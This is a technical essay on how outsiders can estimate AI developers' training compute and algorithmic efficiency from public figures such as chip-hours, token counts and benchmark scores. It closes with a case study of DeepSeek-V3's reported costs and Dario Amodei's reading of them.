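OpenAI says in the model card that the smaller gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer chip-hours than the larger model. It has 3.6 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 70% as much compute as in the larger model. If OpenAI ran both at the same utilization, the smaller model must have trained on about a seventh as many tokens.

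### Cluster size and duration give compute

A developer that keeps its FLOP total secret may still disclose its chip count and the length of a run. Suppose Meta had disclosed only that it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s for 78 days, or about 30.7 million chip-hours. A rival who guessed that utilization was between 30% and 45% would have estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the true figure.

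Guesses about utilization often have to span a wider range. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining by two Chinese companies. This is lower than Epoch AI's usual range because the calculation uses the H800, a version of the chip with slower memory and slower connections between chips. The range leaves the compute uncertain by a factor of 2.3, and the estimate of algorithmic efficiency by the same factor.

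Sometimes the type of chip is missing too. The developers of MobileLLM-R1, a small model, reported using 128 GPUs but did not say which kind. They described two pretraining phases of four to five days each and two further phases of one to two days each. *Puro-2B* (2026) converted this into 30,720 to 43,008 GPU-hours and assumed that the chips were Nvidia A100s because an earlier MobileLLM report had named those.

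A rival that knows the size of the cluster but not the duration of the run can still set an upper limit on training compute. Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but that runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. Nine months on a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization comes to about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model trained on that cluster alone is unlikely to have used much more.

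A rival cannot infer the developer's utilization from any of these estimates, because the rival had to assume a utilization to calculate the compute. Inferring it requires an independent compute figure, such as a disclosed total or one calculated from token and parameter counts.

### Tokens per parameter show what the model was built for

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on fewer tokens or a small one on more. The split that gives the best performance is called compute-optimal. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives the best-known estimate, which comes from the 2022 model Chinchilla, as roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter, which is called overtraining. They use extra compute once, during training, to get a smaller model that needs less compute each time someone uses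 it.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds the compute used for serving to the calculation. For example, a developer that expects a 13-billion-parameter model to process 2 trillion tokens for users over its lifetime could get the same quality with 17% less total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. With very heavy use, the best ratio can be thousands of training tokens per parameter. A high ratio is therefore a sign that the developer expected to serve the model widely or wanted it to run on modest hardware.

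Epoch AI lists the ratio for many models:

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per parameter, counting all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 214 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 484 | 16 |

Meta did not overtrain Llama 3.1 405B, although the model's ratio of tokens to parameters is almost twice Chinchilla's. Before the main run, Meta trained many small models on its own data and fitted a scaling law to the results. Under that law, the optimum was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. The 70B model, at 214 tokens per parameter, is clearly past the optimum, and Meta says it trained its smaller models for much longer than was compute-optimal.

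The ratio of training tokens to parameters is harder to interpret for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which look heavily overtrained by active parameters and ordinary by total parameters. A rival would need to know the best ratio for that particular design, and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a poor guide to it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of tokens to active parameters in downloadable models grew 3.1x a year from 2022 to 2025, and that recent models had reached 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

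Overtraining makes a developer's methods look less efficient than they are, because the developer used more training compute than that level of capability required. A rival who knows only the compute and the capability score cannot tell whether the developer overtrained a small model to reduce the compute needed to run it or used poor training methods. With a token count, the rival can work out the ratio of tokens to parameters and correct for overtraining. The correction is small for a model near the optimum, since Meta found that at large scales, small changes in the balance between model size and training tokens hardly affect performance.

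If the developer discloses compute alone, a rival can still guess the ratio and estimate the size:

N = √(F / (6 × r))

where r is the number of tokens per active parameter. For 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a ratio of 40 gives about 400 billion active parameters and a ratio of 400 gives about 126 billion. Because of the square root, a tenfold error in the ratio causes only about a threefold error in the size.

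### What a training total leaves out

These calculations assume that the rival knows what the compute figure covers. Reinforcement learning is one reason it may not. The factor of 6 applies to tokens that the model trains on, but in reinforcement learning the model must first generate its attempts, which takes two operations per parameter per token. If the developer trains on every attempt, the total is eight operations per parameter per token. If it keeps only one attempt in ten, the total rises to 26 for each token it trains on, and the factor of 6 leaves out more than three quarters of the computation.

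Chips also run less efficiently in these later stages. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open model of that name, gives separate utilization figures for each stage because the developer had to calculate total FLOP to classify the model under European Union rules. Utilization reached 21% in pretraining and stayed well below 10% in post-training. Post-training took only about 4,000 of some 250,000 GPU-hours, so the difference hardly affected the total. For a model with a long reinforcement learning stage, a compute estimate based on a single utilization figure could be far off.

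Generating synthetic data, which is text that other models write for use in training, can take more compute than the training itself. *It's All Training* (2026) reports every job in one project that used synthetic data, including development jobs. Generating the data took 10,804 GPU-hours and training took 4,936. These figures leave out the compute for 81,264 requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the project's developers did not have to supply. If they had published only the training hours, they would have disclosed about a third of the GPU-hours the project used.

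Failed and discarded work often goes uncounted as well. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for the stages that led to the released model. The total excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, experimental branches and the computing used for translation. But for the stage that trained the model on long texts, it includes all allocated cluster time, even startup and recovery, so a utilization figure calculated from the total would mix two ways of counting hours.

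T is the number of tokens processed, including repeats, so it may be much larger than the dataset. Training four times on 4 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training once on 16 trillion. A model also learns less from repeated text than from new text. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes a version of the scaling law that replaces T with a smaller, effective number of tokens, on the assumption that the value of repeats decays exponentially.

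Any calculation that uses chip-hours depends on the number format used in training. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed, and a FLOP total counts both kinds of operation equally. A rival who wrongly assumed that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B in 8-bit numbers would calculate a utilization of 17% instead of 35%. If the rival instead estimated compute from chip-hours and an assumed utilization, the same mistake would double the estimate.

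Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose rules that would settle much of this. Their concern is with laws that apply only above a certain amount of compute or spending, since a developer can avoid such a law by counting less. They would have developers:

- count all the compute they use on the way to the final system, including data generation and discarded work
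- leave out free, openly available resources, with a possible exception for ones the developer itself released recently
- leave out work done only to reduce risks to society
- use reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical
- submit an itemized report that an auditor can check

The other two principles are for regulators, who should set separate thresholds for cost and compute and update the rules regularly.

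The most important loophole they describe lets the developer of a distilled model leave out the compute that trained the stronger "teacher" model. Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would allow this, while draft guidelines from the European Commission would count the teacher's compute. Leaving it out would lead a rival to overestimate the developer's efficiency, because some of the new model's capability came from compute that the developer or someone else had already used to train the teacher.

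An itemized report would remove most of these ambiguities and some of the protection they give the developer. With separate totals for pretraining, reinforcement learning and data generation, a reader could apply the right equation to each stage and see how the developer divided its compute among them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that sharing such information with regulators carries a security risk.

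The widest gap is between the final training run and everything a company does to prepare for it. Denain and Wu estimated the share of each company's R&D compute spending that went to the final runs of released models, including post-training.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
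| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs by converting FLOP into chip-hours with the second equation and multiplying by a rental price. Their estimates of the final runs' share of R&D spending are rough. A single video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

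These shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs, so each dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. Still, a company like OpenAI could report a total several times larger if it counted all its research compute instead of just the final run. A rival who mistook one total for the other would misjudge the company's algorithmic efficiency by the same factor.

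## How accurate such estimates are

Even if everyone agrees on what a compute total covers, one pair of compute and capability figures is better evidence about a single model than about its developer, because a company's own models can differ in efficiency as much as different companies' methods do. An outsider also has to decide which causes of a high score count as efficiency. A model may score well because it was trained on a stronger model's outputs or because it uses more computation when answering.

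### Efficiency differences among 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, set out to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from its developer's private methods. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models. Their measure of capability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, corrected for random guessing. For compute, they multiplied parameters by training tokens by 6. They then fitted

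ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

where y is the score as a fraction and C is training compute in FLOP. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which turns the usual S-shaped curve into a straight line. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789, enough to take a model from 50% to 69%. The period term covers progress that all developers share, the developer term covers a company's lasting advantage, and the model term is whatever remains.

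Mertens and colleagues convert each of these effects into a compute multiplier:

M = 10^(effect / 0.789)

Shared progress added 0.692 between the first period (ending in September 2023) and the last (starting in July 2024), which makes M about 7.5x. Each company's developer effect is relative to a group of small developers. The ranges in this table extend about two standard errors either way.

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute multiplier | Approximate 95% range |
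|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3x | 0.6x to 8x |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 4.8x | 1x to 23x |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6.2x | 2x to 19x |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 8.7x | 0.2x to 380x |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10.5x | 0.2x to 550x |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13x | 0.2x to 950x |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60.5x | 37x to 99x |
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61x | 41x to 92x |

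The estimate for OpenAI is almost useless because its range is so wide. OpenAI's methods could be anywhere from a fifth as efficient as a small developer's to hundreds of times as efficient. One possible cause is that OpenAI doesn't disclose its compute. For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues relied on guesses from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which supplied parameter and token counts for 16 models. If the guesses for one company were all too high by the same factor, its multiplier would be too low by that factor, and the standard error would not reflect this bias.

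But undisclosed compute is only one possible cause. Mertens and colleagues normally required more than three models from a developer, but they included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI under an exception for well-known companies. These companies also train much larger models than the small developers, so the comparison extends the fitted line a long way. The slope of that line has a standard error of 0.192 per decade of compute. Over 3.6 decades, an error of that size would shift a developer's effect by 0.69, which is as large as OpenAI's standard error. Exact compute figures from OpenAI would not by themselves remove this problem.

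Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer 0.3, while the model term subtracted 1.3. However, the compute figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 FLOP, is one of the guesses. If it is ten times too high, compute contributed 2.1 and the model term subtracted only 0.5. The large negative model term could therefore mean that GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model or that the compute guess is too high.

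Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 guesses and still found that compute was the main source of frontier growth. The best model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation from the model's total parameters. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 19 times less. Using the lower figure with the same slope reduces compute's contribution to the gain since Llama 2 from 1.5 to about 0.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. The check therefore supports the finding less than it appears to, and the same overcount probably helps explain why DeepSeek has the lowest multiplier in the table.

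The spread among individual models matters most to someone who has only one compute-capability pair. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for compute, period and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. If that spread is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, one model in five differs from its developer's average efficiency by a factor of more than 6.4. Suppose one developer's methods are on average three times as efficient as another's, and each discloses the compute of one model. If the spread also follows a bell curve on that scale, the less efficient developer will appear more efficient about 30% of the time.

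Two flagship models probably differ less than this. The data include small, specialized and fine-tuned models, and a company's methods improve within a period, both of which add to the model term. So part of the 41x is a real difference in efficiency between models and the rest is error, but the regression can't separate the two.

### Compute that trained a teacher

A distilled "student" model can look very efficient because its compute total leaves out the compute that trained its teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability and took only 3% as much compute to train. An outsider who knew only the student's compute would estimate that its developer's methods were about 33 times as efficient as the teacher's. But training both models took 103% of the teacher's compute, so counting both makes the student's efficiency slightly lower than the teacher's.

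The 33x reduction in compute is correct for someone who already has the teacher and wants to reproduce most of its abilities, but it is badly wrong as an estimate of how little compute the developer could have used to reach that capability from scratch.

Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as part of a company's secret sauce, and the top two companies in their ranking both used them. Microsoft trained phi-4 heavily on synthetic text, some of it from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI puts the compute for generating this text at about 25% of phi-4's pretraining budget, not including the compute used to train GPT-4o. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger trained model and training what was left to imitate the original. Mertens and colleagues list Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth of what Google's Flan-UL2 needed for a similar score. The FLOP count for Minitron 4B leaves out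 the compute used to train the larger model.

Distillation distorts these estimates less for frontier models, because a student mostly reproduces abilities that its teacher already has. Epoch AI's February 2026 review makes this point, but its author also sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a leading model when it came out, from GPT-4.5. If the developer also disclosed the teacher's compute, a rival could correct for distillation, but the rival would still have to decide how to divide that compute among several students.

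### Methods whose advantage grows with scale

The baseline used so far assumes that a better method multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small transformers and small LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. The fitted curves were

L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for transformers

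L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for LSTMs

where L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is an estimate of the lowest loss that any model could reach on this text. To get within 3.4 of that floor, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To get within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Setting the two curves equal shows that each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

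Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated from these experiments, the largest of which used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. That is a span of at least four orders of magnitude. They could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360x since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes, the move to transformers and the later correction of the balance between model size and training data. The total is very sensitive to the fitted curves, and could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x if the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller. An earlier version, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gave 6,930x.

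How much this affects an efficiency estimate depends on the reference models. If two companies train similar transformers with similar amounts of compute, both get the same advantage from scale, so it cancels out. If the reference models use a design that scales less well, a developer can look more efficient just because it used more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary transformers.

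Two results are somewhat reassuring about recent models. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four refinements that developers had added to transformers since 2017, the exponent changed only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.089. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the return to compute between 2022 and 2025. Neither result covers reinforcement learning, which could scale differently.

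### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

A little extra training can raise a model's score a lot, as it did with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o, using less than 10% more compute. At its high setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, against 48% for GPT-4o. On Epoch AI's earlier trend of 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, those 29 points correspond to about 260 times as much compute. But Epoch AI's February review gives an estimate of only about 10x for the gain from early reasoning models. The two figures differ by a factor of 26, and knowing o1's exact training compute would not settle which to use.

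Part of o1's improvement came from thinking time, which doesn't count towards training compute, so the same model can appear more or less efficient depending on how long it thinks. A commenter on Scher's post pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, when it reasons at length and 41 when it does not. Its training compute is the same in both cases. Access to tools such as web search can raise a score further.

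Studies differ in how they handle the compute that reasoning models use for thinking. Mertens and colleagues dropped ten reasoning models because their data did not record it. Scher kept such models at their highest reasoning setting and ignored the compute used for thinking, arguing that it is usually small for any one task. Ignoring it is reasonable when estimating how cheaply a dangerous capability could spread. But it would mislead a rival comparing two companies' training methods, because the company whose models think for longer would look better at training them.

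A rival can reduce the problem by giving both models the same thinking budget or by switching reasoning off. Neither step removes the effects of reinforcement learning, so the rival also needs to know whether the training compute total includes that stage.

### Specialized models and better data

A developer can also raise its score by concentrating on the subjects outsiders test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the spread between the 90th and 10th percentiles widened from 41x to 186x. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics.

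By the same logic, broad training can look inefficient on a narrow test. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on public datasets from different years and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, where knowledge of code and patents was of little use. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages.

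Patel and Han mainly wanted to separate the contribution of data from that of model design. They combined datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by 12.0x, and better recipes cut it by 3.7x. Multiplying the two gains would give 44x, but the measured combined gain was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among refinements to model design. Multiplying the refinements' separate gains would give 21.7x, but together they gave 7.9x. A rival that tried to explain a developer's total efficiency by multiplying the published gains from known techniques would therefore overestimate their combined effect, and might wrongly conclude that the developer had no secrets.

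Algorithmic efficiency as defined here includes better data, so the ratio is still correct when data quality differs, but its name is misleading. A developer with a 12x advantage may have an ordinary architecture and an excellent collection of text. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text as well.

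### Why published rates of progress disagree

An outsider who compares a new model with older ones has to correct for the field's progress in the meantime, but published rates of progress range from less than 2x to about 60x a year. For example, a new model that looks ten times as efficient as reference models from a year earlier would be about six times as efficient as its contemporaries if the field improves 1.6x a year, but less efficient than they are if the field improves 16x a year.

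For some time the standard figure was about 3x a year, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The study covered only pretraining, and the period included the move from LSTMs to transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) uses work by Gundlach and colleagues to argue that the method counts gains from growing compute as gains from new ideas. Suppose transformers' advantage over LSTMs were ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. A field that adopted transformers in 2018 and then only bought more chips would appear to have made another 10x of algorithmic progress.

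Byrnes, who says he is not an expert on training language models, thinks that improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, come to less than 10x, or about 30% a year. He also doubts Amodei's estimate of 4x a year. If a company buys more chips and its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, its engineers may work hard to restore it to 60%. Byrnes suspects that Amodei would count this as a 1.5x gain, although the company has only returned to where it started. Such a gain would not affect algorithmic efficiency measured in FLOP.

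*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) measured progress with the data and model size held fixed, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Compared with GPT-2 from 2019, the results showed a gain of about 1.6x a year, almost all of it from using fewer operations rather than from using the chips more efficiently. Including better use of data raised the rate to about 2.2x a year. Some of the winning tricks may work only on small models, and because the contest fixes model size, the estimate misses any gain that appears only at larger scales.

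Scher's estimates of 16x and 60x are at the high end because they measure catch-up to a capability that some model already has. Later developers can learn from the first model's output and know that the capability is achievable. Scher kept distilled models in the data for this reason, whereas Ho and colleagues tried to exclude them from their main estimate of 6x.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it covers |
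|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | Public data and recipes at small scale, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach | 1.6x | Fixed data and model size, 2019–2026 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | Pretraining methods extrapolated to frontier scale, 2012–2023 |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3x | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | Capability across many benchmarks, mostly without distilled models |
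| Epoch AI's February review | 10x | One researcher's judgement, including post-training |
| Scher | 16x to 60x | Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025 |

Scher's method depends heavily on unusual models. Early versions gave 200x a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute figures for a few models, and the method treats a model with a mistakenly low figure as the one that needed the least compute to reach its level. In the comments, Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked with Ho on the 6x estimate, argued that the result was high mainly because two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, set a high starting point. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell only to 44x, so Shah withdrew the claim. Shah still thinks the figures are too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained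 for the benchmarks, but agrees that 3x is too low for catch-up.

Different definitions explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. According to Epoch AI's February review, the error bars on the published pretraining estimates run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. One of the review's checks, a comparison of two OpenAI models with about the same training compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025, suggests 2x to 5x a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that the rate of efficiency progress accounted for more of the uncertainty in a forecast of AI progress than all the other inputs combined.

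A rival can avoid most of this dispute by using reference models of about the same age as the one it is studying.

### What a rival laboratory can do better

Most of these errors come from having only public data. A leading AI laboratory has its own scaling experiments, which can give very regular results. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted within each design explained at least 98% of the variation in loss, while the regression across developers by Mertens and colleagues explained only 53% of the variation in benchmark scores. This comparison overstates the laboratory's advantage, because benchmark scores are noisier than loss and Gundlach and colleagues used tiny models. Even so, the laboratory knows its own return to compute far better than an outsider could.

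The laboratory also has private tests, which a developer cannot train for because it has never seen the questions, and it can give every model the same tools and thinking time. However, the laboratory cannot learn from tests how the other developer counted its compute, or from benchmark scores alone how much of the model's ability came from a teacher model.

A second disclosure from the same developer would help with some of these errors, since any that affect both models equally cancel in the ratio between them. How much it helps depends on how similar the errors are. Let s be the typical error in one estimate, measured in decades, and ρ the correlation between the errors in the two. The typical error in the ratio is then

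s × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

The typical error in the ratio between two models is smaller than s, the error in a single estimate, only if the correlation ρ between their errors is greater than 0.5. Mertens and colleagues found a 41x spread among models. If all of that spread is error, s is about 0.63 decades, or a factor of 4.3. The ratio between two models would then typically be off by a factor of 7.8 if their errors are uncorrelated, or 2.5 if the correlation is 0.8.

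The correlation is likely to be high when a developer reuses a training recipe at a larger scale and low when it changes how it builds models. For example, if a developer trained last year's model from scratch but distilled this year's from an unreleased teacher, the teacher's contribution would look like rapid progress in efficiency.

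## DeepSeek-V3, a published figure read by rivals and markets

In December 2024, DeepSeek published a report on its model V3 that gave the model's size, the number of training tokens and the chip-hours used to train it. By late January, a popular claim was that a Chinese company had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic used the same figures to argue that V3 had cost about as much as anyone should have expected. The two readings differed mainly in what they compared V3's cost with.

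### What DeepSeek disclosed

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024), the company pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips for just under two months. The report also breaks down the cost.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
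|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The dollar figures rest on an assumed rental price. At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million.

At six operations per active parameter per token, training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is 11.5 times as much, and used 11 times as many chip-hours. The two ratios are close because each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second in both runs, even though DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format. Almost all of the elevenfold gap in chip-hours therefore came from DeepSeek-V3 needing fewer operations.

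The estimate of DeepSeek's efficiency advantage depends on which scores are compared alongside the compute figures. DeepSeek tested both models itself, as base models (before post-training) and as finished chat models. The last column of this table shows each difference in score converted into a multiple of compute, then multiplied by 11.5. The conversions use slopes from earlier sections: InfiX's loss curve for prediction error, the regression by Mertens and colleagues for MMLU-Pro, and Epoch AI's 12 points per tenfold increase in compute for GPQA Diamond.

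| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Implied efficiency of V3 relative to Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting text, base models (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 | about 10x |
| MMLU-Pro, chat models | 73.3 | 75.9 | about 17x |
| MMLU-Pro, base models | 52.8 | 64.4 | about 50x |
| GPQA Diamond, chat models | 51.1 | 59.1 | about 50x |

The two base models predict ordinary text about equally well, but V3 is far ahead on academic questions, mathematics and code, possibly because DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and programming in its training data. V3's chat scores also benefited from training examples that DeepSeek generated with an early version of R1, its reasoning model. The cost table does not list R1. When DeepSeek tried the same technique on an older model, the score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2, and the average answer became twice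 as long.

Even the lowest estimate, 10x, is far above the 1.8x that a field improving 4x a year would have gained in the five months since Llama 3.1 405B came out. But this gap is weaker evidence of a breakthrough than it seems, because Llama 3.1 405B was an easy model to beat. Shah had named it as one of two inefficient models that could distort estimates of progress, and it came out somewhat below Epoch AI's reference models in a held-out test.

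### Amodei's reading

Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o instead. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), reasoned in three steps:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls by about 4x a year, so a model of Sonnet's quality should by then have been 3 to 4 times cheaper to train.
2. V3 was weaker than the American models by about 2x on the scaling curve, meaning that a model as weak as V3 should have cost half as much even without any progress.
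3. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so V3 would be "on trend" if it cost about an eighth as much as the American models of a year before.

He concluded that DeepSeek was at best on trend, and probably below it. He did think the company had made real innovations, mostly in engineering efficiency, and said Anthropic had noticed V3 when it came out, a month before the public did.

Written as a formula, the expected ratio of costs is

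R = g^t × q

where g is the yearly fall in cost, t is the time between the two training runs in years, and q is the allowance for weaker performance. Amodei calls his value for g a guess. A paper by his team in 2020 had put algorithmic progress at about 1.68x a year. He raised that to 4x because progress had probably sped up and because the old figure left out better hardware and better use of it. His 4x is therefore a trend in cost, and it isn't directly comparable with rates that count only FLOP.

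The value of t is more doubtful. Amodei says that Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote and that DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December. He describes the American models as 7 to 10 months older than V3, but multiplying by a full 4x assumes a gap of 12 months. This table shows how much the difference matters when q is 2.

| Yearly fall in cost | Expected ratio, runs 7 to 10 months apart | Expected ratio, runs 12 months apart |
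|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.8 to 5.0 | 6 |
| 4x | 4.5 to 6.3 | 8 |
| 6x | 5.7 to 8.9 | 12 |

Based on the trend and his own dates, V3 should be about 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper to train than Sonnet, so a ratio of 8 would be somewhat better than the trend.

The 2x allowance is reasonable for Sonnet, and Amodei considers it generous to DeepSeek. In DeepSeek's own tests, Sonnet beat V3 78.0 to 75.9 on MMLU-Pro and 65.0 to 59.1 on GPQA Diamond. With the same slopes as before, those gaps correspond to 1.4x and 3.1x in compute. Sonnet also beat V3 50.8 to 42.0 at fixing real software problems, though V3 was well ahead in mathematics. The allowance is harder to defend for GPT-4o, which scored below V3 on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

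Amodei had an interest in the outcome because he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend American export controls on chips, which many people thought V3 had discredited. But his method is sound, and anyone can replace his inputs with their own.

### What "a few $10M's" gave away

To rebut the claim about billions, Amodei had to say something about what his own company had spent. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that "cost a few $10M's to train", and that he would not give an exact number. His company, which scored zero on the Transparency Index's compute indicators, had publicly disclosed a rough range.

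Amodei never stated the limits of the band. If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $90 million, dividing by DeepSeek's $5.576 million gives a cost ratio of about 4 to 16. Amodei did not make this calculation, and it assumes that DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour is accurate. Nearly every expected ratio in the table above falls within that range, so the band alone is too wide to show whether V3 beat the trend.

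Amodei gives no number, but his conclusion narrows the range for a reader who takes the essay literally. If V3 was at best on trend, and on trend means 8 times cheaper, then Sonnet cost at most 8 × $5.576 million, or about $45 million. The ratio would then be between 4 and 8, which halves the top of the range.

A rival could then estimate Sonnet's compute. At $2 per chip-hour and 340 trillion operations a second per chip, $20 million to $90 million buys between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's reference models would have needed about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match Sonnet's scores, so Anthropic's efficiency relative to them would be between 0.7 and 3. If the cost is capped at $45 million, the range becomes 1.3 to 3, which would make Anthropic more efficient than the reference models even at the low end. The weakest assumptions are the price and speed of the chips, since Anthropic may have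 paid a different rate or used different hardware.

Amodei volunteered two other details that help with such an estimate. He gave the approximate dates of the training run, which let a rival correct for progress in the field. He also denied rumours that Anthropic had trained Sonnet with the help of a larger or more expensive model, so a rival who believes him need not adjust the estimate for that help.

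### What outsiders could check

Amodei accepted the $6 million figure for the sake of argument but noted that nobody outside DeepSeek could be completely sure of it. DeepSeek had released V3's weights, the trained values of its parameters, so anyone could confirm the model's size, but the weights don't show how many tokens DeepSeek trained the model on.

The compute estimate depends as much on the token count as on the model's size. If DeepSeek had used 29.6 trillion tokens, twice the stated number, the training compute would double and the 11.5x advantage over Llama would shrink to 5.8x. The reported chip-hours are a partial check. They imply that each chip processed the stated tokens at about 17% of its peak 8-bit speed, assuming that an H800 calculates as fast as an H100. The chips could not have processed six times as many tokens in the same hours, but they might have processed twice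 as many. A company willing to misstate its token count could also misstate its chip-hours.

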